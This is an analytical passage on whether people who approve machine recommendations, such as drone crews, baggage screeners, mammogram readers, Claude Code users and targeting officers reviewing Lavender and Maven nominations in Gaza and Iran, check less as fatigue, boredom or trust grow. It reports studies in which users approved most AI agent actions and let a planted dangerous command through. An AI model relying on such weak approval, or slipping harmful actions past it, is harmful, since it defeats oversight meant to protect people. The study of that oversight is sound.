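|---|---|---|---|
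| Time on task | Unbroken work on one task | A break or a change of duty | Operators miss more errors, with most of the loss in the first half-hour |
| Sleep loss | Long hours awake, made worse by the body clock's low point before dawn | Sleep | Operators skip checks to save effort, or add checks because they fear a mistake |
| Disengagement | Too little to do | Work that needs attention | Operators look away or check without thinking, or check more to pass the time |

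For sleep loss and disengagement, theory allows checking to move either way.

### The same aid by day and after a night awake

The German team behind the life-support experiments also tested sleep-deprived people. Thirty-two engineering students ran the simulated space-capsule system twice, a week apart. One session lasted from 10 a.m. to 2 p.m. and the other from 4 a.m. to 8 a.m., after the students had been awake for at least 20 hours. Half did the day session first.

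Each session had five 40-minute blocks. The students diagnosed faults alone in the first and last blocks and with an aid in the middle three. Half used the version that only named the fault, and the other half used the version that also carried out the repair. The aid was right about all 18 faults in the first session and the first 18 in the second, then misdiagnosed the 19th.

Every student had therefore seen the same 36 correct diagnoses before the first failure and had worked for the same length of time that day. So neither experience with the aid nor time on task can explain a gap between the group that met the failure by day and the group that met it by night.

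| | Day | Night |
|---|---|---|
| Sleepiness, from 1 (wide awake) to 7 (almost asleep) | 2.4 | 4.7 |
| Average reaction time in a separate test | 293 ms | 309 ms |
| Necessary readings opened | 92% | 97% |
| Time from alarm to repair order | 19.6 s | 22.7 s |
| Students who accepted the wrong diagnosis | 7 of 16 | 1 of 16 |

The sleepy students reacted more slowly but checked more thoroughly, and they caught the error more often (94 percent at night, against 56 percent by day). With only 16 people in each group, the 95 percent confidence interval for the difference is wide, from about 7 to 61 percentage points. The figures for checking are more reliable because each of the 32 students served as their own control.

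The students caught more errors at night, apparently because they had gathered more evidence and not simply because they rejected more diagnoses. With the aid's help, they ordered the correct repair first more than 98 percent of the time, with no difference between day and night. In signal detection terms, this looks more like better sensitivity than a looser criterion for rejecting.

Skipped checks explain much of the daytime failure. The seven students who accepted the wrong diagnosis had opened an average of only 62 percent of the readings needed to check it, while the nine who caught it had opened them all. But in the team's other experiment, most of those who accepted the wrong diagnosis had opened every reading and still missed the contradiction. Sleep loss may do less to prevent mistakes made after a full check.

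The seven had also been checking less as the session went on, even though checking across all the students did not fall significantly. A decline among a minority may not show in the average. But the analysis included the final, failed check in the trend, which makes the seven's decline look steeper.

### Why tired people might check more

The researchers had thought the opposite more likely, because people who had lost sleep sampled less information in earlier work on similar control tasks. They explain their result with the psychologist Robert Hockey's compensatory control theory, which holds that people under strain try harder to protect the goal they consider most important and let their performance on lesser goals decline.

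Some of the results fit this well. The students rated their effort as higher at night. They also became slower at a side task, clicking on an icon, as the night session went on, even while the aid was helping. By day, the aid had made them faster at it. However, they recorded carbon dioxide levels, another side task, on time about as often at night as by day.

The researchers also suggest that the students may have checked more to keep themselves awake. If so, the benefit should disappear when operators are already busy. A third possibility is that sleep loss makes people less willing to take risks, as two earlier studies found. Operators might then also reject more correct nominations, at least when the evidence is less clear than a row of gauges.

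Compensation also takes time. The students needed about three seconds longer per fault at night. An operator whose time per nomination rose from 19.6 to 22.7 seconds could handle 159 an hour instead of 184. If more than 159 an hour arrived, the operator would have to drop the extra checks or let the queue grow.

The extra effort also hid an impairment. With the aid that carried out repairs, students identified faults as quickly at night as by day. When the researchers removed the aid for the last block, those students slowed down much more at night than by day. A targeting cell that lost its software before dawn might slow down in the same way.

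The experiment covered one night and one failure, and its healthy student participants could go home and sleep afterwards. They knew they were exhausted, and people probably have to notice that they are impaired before they can compensate for it. A crew member who has slept badly for three months may have stopped noticing. An alarm also announced every fault, so the students never had to spot one themselves. Operators are alerted to nominated targets in much the same way, but they get no alert for targets the software misses.

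Sleep loss may do more harm when the situation changes. Ferguson's *Research shows sleep loss impedes decision making in crisis* describes a Washington State University experiment on how well people adapt to the unexpected. Of the 26 adults in the experiment, 13 went 62 hours without sleep, according to *Sleep loss hinders decision making in high risk situations*. The researchers concluded that sleep loss makes it harder to adapt to new information. This does not contradict the German result, because those students stayed awake only about a third as long. An exhausted operator might catch one plainly wrong nomination and still be slow to realise that the software has begun to misread a new type of vehicle.

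### Drone crews on rotating shifts

The best-known field study of drone crews, *Effects of Shift Work and Sustained Operations* (Thompson, Lopez and colleagues, 2006), followed 28 crew members at Nellis Air Force Base in Nevada who were operating Predator drones on missions over Afghanistan and Iraq. Twelve were pilots, 13 were sensor operators (who control the cameras) and three were intelligence staff. The unit had been working around the clock for more than 1,000 days. Its shifts lasted eight and a half hours, and pilots switched between day, evening and night shifts every week or two.

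The crew members took short tests before and after a shift. Their average reaction time was 10.9 percent longer after the shift, with the largest increase on the night shift. They also solved 5.1 percent fewer arithmetic problems correctly per minute, but the share of their answers that were correct did not change significantly.

Thompson and colleagues attribute the slower reactions to lapses of attention. Their results fit a general slowing better, because the number of very slow responses did not rise significantly over the shift and even the fastest tenth of responses slowed by 7 percent.

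The pilots also flew a short manoeuvre in a simulator. After a shift, their airspeed errors nearly tripled, their control of altitude improved slightly, and their control of heading did not clearly change. The display showed how fast altitude and heading were changing, but pilots had to work out the change in airspeed themselves. Thompson and colleagues think this extra mental work made airspeed control more vulnerable to fatigue. If they are right, a tired operator might still be able to compare a vehicle with its outline on the screen but struggle to check it against coordinates and earlier footage.

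Many of the crew were chronically tired. Based on questionnaires, 54 percent may have had shift work sleep disorder (lasting sleep problems caused by a work schedule), compared with 7 percent of a reference group from radar surveillance aircraft. But they slept about seven hours a day, so the quality of their sleep may have mattered more than its length. The experiment with students did not include this long-term sleep debt.

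None of these tests measured how often the crews caught a machine's errors. Their slower reactions are good evidence that they were tired, but do not show whether they would have caught more or fewer errors. The German students were about 5 percent slower at night than by day in a similar reaction test, yet they caught more of the aid's errors at night.

Later surveys have the same limitation. Air & Space Forces Magazine reported that Predator crews questioned in December 2006 gave answers that were "essentially unchanged". AviationPros' *Research from A.P. Tvaryanas and co-authors in the Area of Fatigue Published* describes a survey that also used fatigue questionnaires, with 66 crew members, a year after their unit changed its shift schedule. In a survey of more than 800 drone crew between 2009 and 2011, 46 percent of Predator and Reaper pilots reported high stress. According to Air & Space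 Forces Magazine, the main causes included long hours, frequent shift changes and the "mind numbing" task of watching sensor feeds.

Two older Army simulations, reported in *Crew Simulations for Unmanned Aerial Vehicle (UAV) Applications* (1998), measured work with targets over a full shift. In the first, four two-person crews each flew three missions of 8 to 10 hours. Their performance did not decline over a mission or from one mission day to the next, though there were signs of trouble at night. In the second, 16 operators working alone did no worse at night than by day.

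Thompson and colleagues describe the first experiment's night result more strongly, saying that crews on the long flights were significantly worse at detecting and recognising targets at night, while crews on three-hour flights were not. The experiment had only eight people, so neither the night result nor the lack of a decline over ten hours is secure. The crews also had to find targets themselves rather than check a machine's choices.

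### Four hours with almost nothing to do

Two-thirds of the crew at Nellis reported at least moderate boredom. Those who scored higher on a boredom questionnaire reacted more slowly both before and after the shift, but they did not slow down more during it. Boredom therefore does not seem to explain why the crews got slower.

Predator shifts can last 12 hours, most of them spent watching and waiting, according to MIT News' *Driving drones can be a drag*. *Boredom and Distraction in Multiple Unmanned Vehicle Supervisory Control* (Cummings, Mastracchio and colleagues, 2013) reports a four-hour simulation of these conditions, in which the operator's input was needed only every 10, 20 or 30 minutes. *Assessing the Impact of Low Workload in Supervisory Control* (Hart, 2010) gives a fuller account of what appears to be the same experiment, with usable data from 30 people.

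Each participant supervised four unmanned vehicles that largely planned their own routes. The participant chose areas to search, labelled each target as hostile, friendly or unknown, and approved each missile launch. Only four targets appeared in the four hours. Participants sat three to a room with snacks, phones and internet access, while cameras recorded where they were looking.

Participants paid full attention to the simulation for 34 percent of the time, divided their attention for 22 percent and ignored it for 44 percent. Full attention fell over the first three hours and then levelled off. More attentive participants tended to find and destroy targets faster, but the correlation was modest (0.37) and just missed statistical significance.

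The best performer gave the task her full attention for 75 percent of the session. The runner-up did almost as well despite arguing about politics for much of a two-hour stretch, because he looked back at his screen about 42 times an hour. Another of the top eight ignored the simulation for 70 percent of the session.

These results offer only limited reassurance about target confirmation. An operator can notice a new target or a launch-approval window at a glance, but a wrong nomination looks much like a correct one, and the operator has to study it to see the difference. The scores rewarded finding and destroying targets quickly, and Hart lists no measure of whether people caught the software's errors.

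Bored operators may also interfere with software that is working well. The mission required participants to act only about 2 percent of the time, but they were active 11 percent of the time, mostly revising plans and adding searches. Those who intervened more found targets faster, but their vehicles were worse at tracking the targets afterwards because the changes interrupted the automatic planner. Operators confirming targets might similarly second-guess correct nominations to pass the time, though in Wohleber et al.'s strike-authorization study the less engaged participants followed the software as much as the others.

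People also differ greatly in how they cope with boredom. In *Using Variable-Rate Alerting to Counter Boredom in Human Supervisory Control*, Mkrtchyan, Macbeth and colleagues ran nine MIT students through two four-hour sessions on the same simulator, with six targets in each. These students ignored the task only 12 percent of the time. They were less prone to boredom than average and earned $400 for the two sessions, compared with $125 for the single session in the earlier experiment. Either difference could explain why they paid more attention, and nine students are too few to show which mattered more.

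Even these students watched less closely in the second session, held on a different day. Several told Mkrtchyan and colleagues that they now knew the system and did not have to monitor it as much to feel that the mission was going well. Time on task cannot explain the change, because both sessions were equally long, but some of the novelty had probably worn off.

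## What happens to working inspectors and supervisors over weeks and months

Laboratory participants know they are in a test, and they go home after a few hours. Airport baggage screeners and the specialists who read mammograms do similar checking for years, looking for real weapons and cancers. They must judge every image, and nearly always the right answer is that nothing is wrong. Clearing a bag that contains a knife is equivalent to a wrong approval, and the hit rate, the share of threats that screeners stop, corresponds to the catch rate.

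Few researchers have studied the vigilance decrement in people at work. Taylor-Phillips, Jenkinson and colleagues (2024), in *Fatigue and vigilance in medical experts detecting breast cancer*, counted 608 studies of it in a medical database, but only four of people doing their real jobs. Of the two on radar operators, a wartime study found a decline after 30 to 45 minutes, and a later study of 16 operators found none. The other two were on baggage screeners and mammogram readers. The count leaves out at least one airport study, but the laboratory literature is still far larger.

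### Baggage screeners over four months

*Time on task and task load in visual inspection* (Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues, 2023) followed 41 screeners at a European airport for 18 weeks. Nineteen kept to the usual sessions of about 20 minutes, the European limit, and 22 could screen for up to an hour. They worked in a quiet room away from the checkpoint and took about four seconds per image, judging 436,512 images in 2,376 sessions. The software occasionally inserted a picture of a prohibited item into the X-ray of a real bag, and the hit rate is the share of these items that screeners caught.

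The two groups had almost the same hit rate, 85.5 percent with long sessions and 85.7 percent with short ones. Within the long sessions, the effect of time depended on load, the number of images a screener had been judging per minute. The table shows hit rates for a typical screener around midday, calculated from the study's published coefficients. "Early" and "late" are one standard deviation before and after the average time into a session, and low and high load are one standard deviation below and above the average load.

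| Load | Early in the session | Late in the session |
|---|---|---|
| Low | 87% | 88% |
| Average | 87% | 85% |
| High | 87% | 81% |

The small fall at average load could be chance. At high load, misses rose from 13 to 19 in 100. Whatever the load, screeners also decided faster as a session went on and sent slightly fewer bags for a manual search (from about 11.7 to 11.0 percent of bags at average load). Buser and colleagues think the screeners were saving effort, as dynamic-allocation theory predicts. They could not tell whether the screeners had become less able to see threats or less willing to report them, because the airport did not record which of the searched bags were harmless.

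Buser and colleagues summarize an earlier airport study in which Meuter and Lacherez (2016) found much the same over sessions of up to 30 minutes. When screeners judged fewer than about five images a minute, their hit rate held steady. Above that pace, it fell from 94 percent to 92 percent after 20 minutes and 87 percent after 30, so the share of threats they missed more than doubled.

Neither study assigned load at random. Buser and colleagues calculated it from the number of images each screener judged per minute, so a screener who skimmed would be counted as having a high load. Some of the decline at "high load" may therefore come from screeners hurrying for their own reasons rather than from a long queue of bags.

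The results for the last part of the hour are also weaker than the length in the study's title suggests. Sessions in the long group averaged 35 minutes. Screeners could stop when they felt tired, and they recorded doing so in 129 of 1,170 sessions. The images from minute 50 onwards therefore come disproportionately from people who still felt fresh, which would make any decline look smaller. In a survey afterwards, 15 of the screeners said the work became difficult after an average of 39 minutes and gave an average ideal length of 32 minutes.

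Over the four months, the long group's hit rate rose. Buser and colleagues attributed the changes during the study to the season, because both groups also searched more bags and took longer over each image as the months passed. But the season may not explain the rise in hit rate, since the short group's did not rise, though the estimate for that group is too imprecise to be sure. Nothing suggests that months of longer sessions wore the screeners down. However, they had already been in the job for about three years on average, so the study could not have detected a decline in their checking during the first months of employment.

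### A larger airport and a longer day

Latscha, Schwaninger and colleagues (2024), in *Performance of X-ray baggage screeners in different work environments*, had far more data, with 642,035 decisions on inserted threats by 1,482 screeners over two years, enough to detect even a tiny decline. The hit rate fell with time on task, and slightly faster at high load. But the decline was small. The study's coefficients imply a fall from early to late in a session of about 87.2 to 86.6 percent at average load, and 87.1 to 86.3 percent at high load. Sessions lasted no more than 25 minutes, so the study would have missed part of the steeper loss that Meuter and Lacherez found between 20 and 30 minutes.

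Differences between screeners were much larger than the effect of time on task, which was less than one percentage point. By the same kind of calculation, a screener one standard deviation above average would catch about 92 percent of threats, and a screener one standard deviation below would catch about 80 percent. A commander worried about missed errors might gain more from choosing who does the checking than from shortening sessions, at least when sessions are already short.

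Latscha and colleagues also found that screeners took almost as long to catch threats at the end of a session as at the beginning, but gave up sooner on the ones they missed, which looks like abandoning the search early. An operator confirming a marked object has less searching to do because the software has already drawn the box, but the evidence that the box is wrong may be elsewhere in the picture or in earlier footage.

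Laboratory tests with professional screeners give similar results. In *Why stop after 20 minutes?*, Buser, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2020) found no decline in performance over an hour of simulated screening, with or without breaks, although breaks reduced distress. The screeners raised fewer false alarms after the first 20 minutes and kept getting faster. In an older experiment that Buser and colleagues describe, screeners worked four one-hour blocks, and their hits, false alarms and decision times were lower in the later hours than in the first. A one-hour test could miss that drop in hits, and a targeting shift lasts longer than an hour.

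These measurements would be difficult to repeat in a targeting cell because each operator would have to see many wrong nominations. Buser (2023), in *Measuring and Maintaining Performance in X-ray Baggage Inspection at Security Checkpoints*, found that an individual screener's hit rate becomes reasonably reliable only after about 100 inserted threats. If 1 percent of nominations were wrong, an operator would have to judge about 10,000 nominations to see 100 wrong ones. At 40 an hour, that takes 250 hours, or more than 30 eight-hour shifts. Pooling operators' results would take less time but would hide the differences between operators, which mattered most at the airport.

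### A million mammograms

In England, two specialists examine every woman's screening mammograms, usually in batches of about 35 to 40 women. If both read a batch in the same order and grow less watchful, they will miss cancers among the same women at the end. Reversing the order for one of them should give every woman at least one fresh reader. Taylor-Phillips, Wallis and colleagues (2016), in *Effect of Using the Same vs Different Order for Second Readings*, tested this in a randomized trial with 360 readers at 46 screening centres and 1,194,147 women.

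Reversing the order made no difference to the detection rate. The readers found cancer in 0.88 percent of women when they worked in opposite orders and in 0.87 percent when they worked in the same order. Earlier records from eight centres had led the researchers to hope for one extra cancer per 2,000 women, but the trial's confidence interval excludes a gain that large. The result was the same in the 16 centres whose software hid the first reader's decision from the second.

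The trial also measured time on task directly, because the software logged each woman's position in the batch. An individual reader was about as likely to find a cancer in the fortieth woman as in the first. But readers became less willing to recall women for more tests, and the share they wanted to recall fell from 6.4 to 4.6 percent over the same 40 cases.

A batch takes only 20 to 30 minutes, and the detection rate doesn't count the cancers a reader misses. In the 2024 follow-up, Taylor-Phillips and colleagues addressed both problems. They combined batches that a reader had completed without a 20-minute pause into runs of up to 200 women, and they added cancers that doctors diagnosed from symptoms in the three years after screening. Most readers took more than two hours to read 200 cases. The recall rate fell from 4.66 percent at the start to 3.69 percent at the hundredth woman and 3.24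 percent at the two-hundredth, while the average time per case fell from 74 to 55 seconds. The readers' ability to find cancer did not change significantly, and Taylor-Phillips and colleagues conclude that accuracy improves with time on task.

The odds of finding a cancer did not change significantly, but the result is compatible with a fairly wide range of changes over many cases. The odds changed by a factor of 0.998 for every five further cases (95 percent confidence interval 0.994 to 1.0008). Compounded over 100 cases, that is a fall of about 4 percent in the odds, with an interval from an 11 percent fall to a 2 percent rise.

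In a Norwegian study of 610,104 women and 148 radiologists, which Taylor-Phillips and colleagues treat as a partial exception, the radiologists found 5 percent fewer cancers and made 19 percent fewer false recalls over the first 100 cases. In England, over the same stretch, recalls fell by 21 percent and the best estimate for cancers is a fall of about 4 percent. The two countries' results barely conflict, although only the Norwegian one reached statistical significance.

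Signal detection theory also predicts a small loss in cancer detection. In the follow-up, false recalls fell from 4.7 percent of healthy women among the first 30 cases after a night's rest to 3.5 percent among cases 91 to 200. If only the response criterion changed, the standard model with two equal bell curves implies that a reader who began by catching 80 percent of cancers would end up catching about 76 percent. The real curves may have different widths, and Taylor-Phillips and colleagues argue that English readers recall women on such slight evidence that a stricter criterion makes them miss almost no additional cancers. They may be right, but the data cannot exclude a loss of a few percentage points.

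Radiologists in Norway made about 50 fewer false recalls for every additional cancer they missed. The equivalent for an operator confirming machine-nominated targets would be rejecting fewer correct nominations over two hours but approving slightly more wrong ones, and a targeting cell might not accept that exchange.

The follow-up also suggests that some of the effect of time on task lasts through a short break. After at least eight hours away, readers began by recalling 5.0 percent of women, but they began at 4.7 percent when the analysis counted any pause of 20 minutes or more as a break.

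### What these workers had

Screeners and mammogram readers sustained their performance much better than people in most laboratory vigilance tasks. One reason is that an image stays on the screen until they move on, whereas in Mackworth's clock test a moment's distraction meant a missed signal. A queued nomination also stays available, at least until it expires. Other features of screening and mammogram reading may not apply to checking nominated targets.

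| | Baggage screeners | Mammogram readers | Confirming operators |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feedback on errors | Immediate, after every inserted threat | Monthly reviews of cancers that surface between screenings | May come late or never |
| Audited performance | The airport can track each person's hit rate | At least 5,000 cases a year, an annual test and comparison with peers | No published catch rates from combat |
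| Freedom to stop | Yes, for those with sessions of up to an hour | Readers largely choose their own pace and breaks | The queue and the shift may decide |
| Machine recommendation | None to accept | None to accept | One with every item |

Nobody has removed these conditions one at a time to see which keeps detection steady. Pace may matter, since the clearest losses in the airport results came when images went by quickly. The effect of feedback is harder to judge because every screener in these studies received it. A screener who misses an inserted gun learns of it seconds later, so never builds up the long record of apparently faultless work that an operator without feedback might.

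Mammogram readers also know that a colleague will look at the same images, that other specialists will settle any disagreement, and that their centre may later learn of a specific cancer that was missed. This could make them more careful, or less careful because somebody else is checking. The trial compared two arrangements of double reading, so it provides no evidence about people who work alone.

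The last row of the table is the most important. A screener has to judge each bag because nothing on the screen supplies a judgment, whereas an operator can approve a nomination without judging it and will usually be right. Airport and hospital records can therefore show how time on task affects trained people, but not how months of working with a reliable aid affect them.

### People who approve a machine's actions

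Some of the largest records of people supervising a mostly reliable machine come from software development. Claude Code is a program from the AI company Anthropic that writes and runs code for a user. Until August 2026, it asked by default for permission before each action. The user could approve or refuse each request, or switch on automatic approval.

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports that users who had completed fewer than 50 sessions approved all of an AI agent's actions automatically in about 20 percent of sessions, while those who had reached 750 did so in over 40 percent. But experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9 percent of its turns (stretches of work between the user's messages), compared with 5 percent for users with around ten sessions.

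Anthropic interprets this as a change of method. In its view, beginners inspect each step before it happens, so they seldom need to interrupt later, while experienced users let the program work and step in when something goes wrong. This is plausible, and it means that a drop in manual approvals may not be a sign of complacency. But the data do not include how many of the program's errors users caught, so they cannot show whether the new method works as well as the old one.

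The interruptions are hard to interpret because users had different reasons for them. In a sample of half a million interruptions, users supplied missing technical information or corrections in 32 percent. In 17 percent, the program was slow, stuck or doing too much, and in others the user had received enough help or changed the requirements. Experienced users may also attempt harder work that needs more steering. Among Anthropic's own staff, interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3 between August and December 2025, while the program's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled.

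Veterans may also differ from beginners in ways that experience didn't cause. The analysis covers people who signed up after 19 September 2025, and Anthropic published it five months later. Anyone who had completed 750 sessions by then had averaged about five a day, and people that keen may have been readier to trust the program from the start. The program also improved during those months, so a user who checked less in January than in October may have been responding sensibly to the improvement. Some users may just have discovered the setting. Isolating trust drift would require following the same people while the software stayed the same.

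Experienced users may supervise well by watching and interrupting, but this depends on being able to undo mistakes. Developers can test code before they release it, and Anthropic estimates that only 0.8 percent of the actions that programs take through its wider service are irreversible. An operator who approves a strike and then sees that the vehicle is a bus may have only a few seconds to abort it, or no time at all.

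High acceptance doesn't take months to develop. Anthropic's *How AI agents shape experts’ judgment calls* (2026) reports an experiment in which 50 professional analysts did a statistical analysis with Claude Code, which favoured a randomly chosen option when a decision came up. The analysts chose that option 86 percent of the time. Such decisions often have more than one reasonable answer, so following the program was not necessarily a mistake, and the experiment covers only one task. The result suggests that dependence may have little room to increase over months, because it can be high on the first day.

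Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97 percent of permission requests, which by itself proves little when most requests are harmless. To better estimate how often users catch dangerous requests, the company had a research firm give 1,053 paid professional testers a coding job and replace one request in each session with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6 percent) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17 percent when the command appeared early in a session and about 5 percent when it came after 50 or more other requests.

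That is a steep relative decline in the direction the complacency account predicts. But it happened within a session, so fatigue increased along with the number of harmless requests, as in most of the laboratory experiments. The testers who reached 50 requests may also have been the ones who clicked fastest all along. And 83 percent approved the dangerous command even early on, so most of the failure preceded any decline.

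The testers worked in an environment built for the study, where a bad command could not damage anything of their own, and Anthropic published the result to justify replacing manual approval with an automated check. For both reasons, the 13.6 percent figure may not apply to a job where lives depend on the answer. The same source reports that Claude Code's users refuse 3 percent of requests to run a command but 39 percent of the plans it presents for approval, which suggests that the form of the question matters a good deal. A plan may simply be more open to objection than a routine command. It also prompts the user to consider what the program is about to do and why, which a box around a vehicle with an approve button beside it may not.

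## What is known from sustained combat use

Outsiders have to rely on official statements, anonymous interviews and leaks to learn how well people check targets in a war. Airports, by contrast, plant test threats and can count how many their screeners miss. The fullest public accounts of wartime checking concern Israel's war in Gaza, where intelligence officers reviewed people marked by a system called Lavender, and the 2026 war on Iran, where US forces used Maven.

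Official records, which a government or armed force publishes under its own name, are good evidence of the rules but weaker evidence that people followed them. Testimony from people who did the work is better evidence of what happened in practice, though the witnesses are few and mostly anonymous. Press reports that relay unnamed officials or unpublished documents are the hardest to check.

### Lavender in Gaza

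The main testimony comes from six Israeli intelligence officers whom Abraham interviewed for *‘Lavender’* (2024), published by +972 Magazine and Local Call. They said that the Lavender system scored almost everyone in Gaza from 1 to 100 on how likely they were to be a militant, so each nomination was a person rather than an object in a photograph. At its peak, the system marked about 37,000 people.

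According to the officers, intelligence staff checked a random sample of several hundred nominations by hand and found that Lavender had correctly identified a link to Hamas 90 percent of the time. About two weeks into the war, the army let officers adopt Lavender's lists without examining the intelligence behind them. A senior officer whom Abraham calls B. said he spent about 20 seconds on each alleged junior militant, just long enough to make sure the person was a man, because the armed groups have no women. "At first, we did checks", he said, but at some point they came to rely on the system.

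B. said that most of Lavender's mistakes happened when a militant had given his phone to a son, a brother or some other man. If he is right, checking only that the target was male missed more than half of the wrong nominations, no matter how alert operators were or how far into a shift they were.

The 90 percent figure measures the machine's reliability, not how often operators caught its errors, and it is uncertain. If the sample contained 300 people, sampling error alone could put the true figure anywhere from about 86 to 93 percent. The figure also depends on who counts as a militant. One officer said the training data included employees of Gaza's Internal Security Ministry, whom he did not consider militants. The score needed to make someone a target also kept changing. On days without enough targets, B. said, the army attacked people with lower scores, and at times the system brought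 up police and civil defence workers. The system's error rate may therefore have risen after the sample was taken, when nobody was checking closely enough to notice.

The Israeli military denies this account. Its official statement, *The IDF's Use of Data Technologies in Intelligence Processing* (IDF, 2024; last updated October 2026), describes Lavender as a database that cross-references existing intelligence. According to the statement, being in the database is not enough to make someone a target. An analyst must identify every target, an authorized intelligence officer must approve it, and an operational commander decides whether to strike. The statement gives no figures for how often Lavender is wrong or how often analysts reject its suggestions.

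The disagreement is partly about rules and partly about practice. If officers skipped checks that the rules required, the military's description of the rules and the officers' description of their work could both be accurate. But the officers also said the army had authorized the shortcut, which the military denies. The military's statement describes the regulations "in force", which leaves open whether commanders relaxed them in the autumn of 2023.

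Later reporting supports parts of the officers' account. In December 2024, The Washington Post reported that the military had required two pieces of intelligence from human sources to support a Lavender prediction, but cut this to one at the start of the war. One soldier said that poorly trained colleagues sometimes attacked people without any corroboration, and another person said that at certain times the only requirement was that the target be male. The sources are anonymous and some may also have spoken to Abraham, so the two investigations may not be fully independent.

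The newspaper also reported that vetting a target from Lavender or Gospel, a related system that mostly proposes buildings and other sites, could take from three minutes to five hours, which doesn't fit a 20-second check for every target. B.'s 20 seconds is one officer's estimate for alleged junior militants after the rules had been relaxed, rather than an average for the war. Other targets probably received more attention.

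Officers had few chances to learn that they had approved the wrong person. In earlier wars, intelligence staff checked after a strike whether it had killed the target and how many civilians had died. According to Abraham's report, republished by Transcend, the army dropped these checks for strikes on junior militants to save time. The air force told officers whether the building had been destroyed, and they went on to the next target.

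They did discover some mistakes. One officer described learning that a man had moved to another house hours before the bomb fell, and that two other families had been in the building. But this error was about the man's location, so it might have made the officer trust the location tracking less without giving him any reason to doubt Lavender's classification of the man as a militant.

### Maven and the school in Minab

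US officials have confirmed that Maven played a large part in the war on Iran. *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026) reports that, according to senior officials, the Pentagon relied on Maven to identify the most important targets and help choose weapons. These statements do not show how carefully people checked Maven's nominations.

On 28 February, in the first hours of the war, a US missile hit a primary school in the southern city of Minab. *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026), a November Newsweek article, gives the toll as 156 civilians, 120 of them children. The school had once been inside a naval compound of Iran's Revolutionary Guard, but a wall had separated the two since some time between 2013 and 2016, according to Amnesty International's analysis of satellite images, as described by Air Force Times.

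By late November, the Pentagon had still not released the findings of its investigation, so every account of its contents is a press report. These reports have changed over time:

- In March, The New York Times (2026) cited officials who thought that new technology was an unlikely cause and human error a likely one. Just Security summarized the preliminary finding as a targeting error caused by outdated Defense Intelligence Agency data.
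- In September, IBTimes UK's *Pentagon Blames AI System for Deadly US Strike* (2026) described an unreleased review that reportedly blamed old intelligence, cuts to the staff who work to prevent civilian harm, and reliance on Maven. Outlook India's *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (2026) likewise reported that investigators found AI-assisted targeting had contributed, along with outdated intelligence.
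- In October, EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026) relayed a Bloomberg report that Maven had recommended the school site as a target.

Retired general David Petraeus believes a person made the final decision. He could be right even if Maven nominated the school, because the software could have worked as designed on bad data and a person could have approved the result.

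"Reliance on Maven" could mean several things. Operators may have approved the nomination without looking at the evidence. That kind of trust had killed people before, as when US Patriot missile crews shot down allied aircraft in 2003. Planners may instead have assumed that the software would flag outdated records, or the Pentagon may have expected Maven to make up for staff cuts. Only the first would be a failure of confirmation in the sense used here. It is not clear from public accounts which of these happened.

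The operators may also have had little chance of catching the error. One person familiar with the strike told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) that the building had been identified as a factory and approved as a target. According to Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*, reviewers who had outdated information and did not compare old and new satellite images would have had little reason to doubt the target. In signal detection terms, their sensitivity to this error would have been close to zero, because the evidence they had made a wrong nomination look correct. A rested, sceptical operator reading the same record would probably have approved the target too.

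According to a Los Angeles Times report relayed by The Decoder, an analyst recorded changes at the site years before the strike, but the military missed the note because its systems did not share information. A check is of little use if the person who later approves the target never sees its result.

The Minab school strike is weak evidence that checking declined during the campaign, because it came so early that nobody had yet spent weeks confirming targets in this war. Fatigue or trust could have played a part, since people who had prepared the target list may already have been tired and some had used Maven in exercises. But most of the reported causes concern the data and how much of it people had to review. Citing The Washington Post, Newswav's *Old intelligence and AI?* reports that hundreds of new locations were added to the lists of potential targets in the weeks before the attack.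 The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* says that analysts could not update all the information before the strikes began.

One source told CNN that officials "knew within days" how this mistake had happened (reported in The New Arab), and AP (2026) reports that the military had evidence of it almost immediately. But it is not public whether anyone told the people who had approved the target. A destroyed school also attracts far more attention than a strike on the wrong truck. Larry Lewis, a former US government adviser on civilian harm, told O'Connor that the biggest risk is that nobody checks the answer afterwards, because a military then cannot know whether its tools are making things better or worse.

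*El mortal ataque a una escuela en Irán*, a press report republished in Spanish by Argentina's defence university, UNDEF, gives Maven's accuracy in identifying objects as about 60 percent, compared with 84 percent for human analysts. These figures don't measure how often people catch the software's errors, which could be more or less than 84 percent of the time when they can see its answer.

### Ordered haste and drift in checking

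I call it ordered haste when orders or a long queue lead an operator to check a target only briefly. Checking drifts when operators could still be thorough but gradually check less, because they are tired or have come to trust the software. The remedies differ, since a rest break won't help an operator ordered to check only the target's sex, and a longer time limit may not help one who no longer expects to find errors.

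With good records, investigators could often tell the causes apart by their timing.

| | Ordered haste | Drift from fatigue | Drift from trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| When checking gets shorter | When the order or the surge in targets arrives | As hours on task accumulate | As experience of correct nominations accumulates |
| Who is most affected | Everyone under the order, including new arrivals | People late in a shift | People who have used the aid longest |
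| What restores checking | A new order or a shorter queue | Rest | Noticing errors |

The testimony about Lavender suggests that operators checked less mainly because of orders. The Washington Post reported that the military cut the required corroboration at the start of the war. If so, the change came before anybody could have been worn down by wartime shifts or learned from weeks of wartime nominations. The broad approval that Abraham describes was also a single decision covering many people. B. said that superiors shouted at his unit to bring them more targets.

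Fatigue is a less likely explanation for the 20-second checks. B. said he did dozens a day, and even 90 would have taken only half an hour, too little to wear him out. Long hours of other work could still have exhausted him, but he said he kept the checks short to save time and because of the machine's record.

That second reason makes it harder to separate the effect of orders from the effect of trust. B. said the brief check became the protocol after people realized that Lavender was right most of the time. Commanders may therefore have come to trust the system after a good result from one sample, and relaxed checking for everybody before any individual's habits had changed. Or officers may already have been skipping checks, and the approval made this official. His remark that "at some point" they relied on the system fits either sequence.

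The witnesses also disagree about the dates. An officer called E. said the army bombed junior militants on a large scale for no more than about two weeks after the war began, and stopped mainly to save bombs. If so, the mass strikes ended at about the time other officers say the army gave its broad approval. Another officer said the army added everyone Lavender marked to its tracking systems a few weeks later. Without firm dates, it is impossible to say how much experience people had with the system when they stopped checking.

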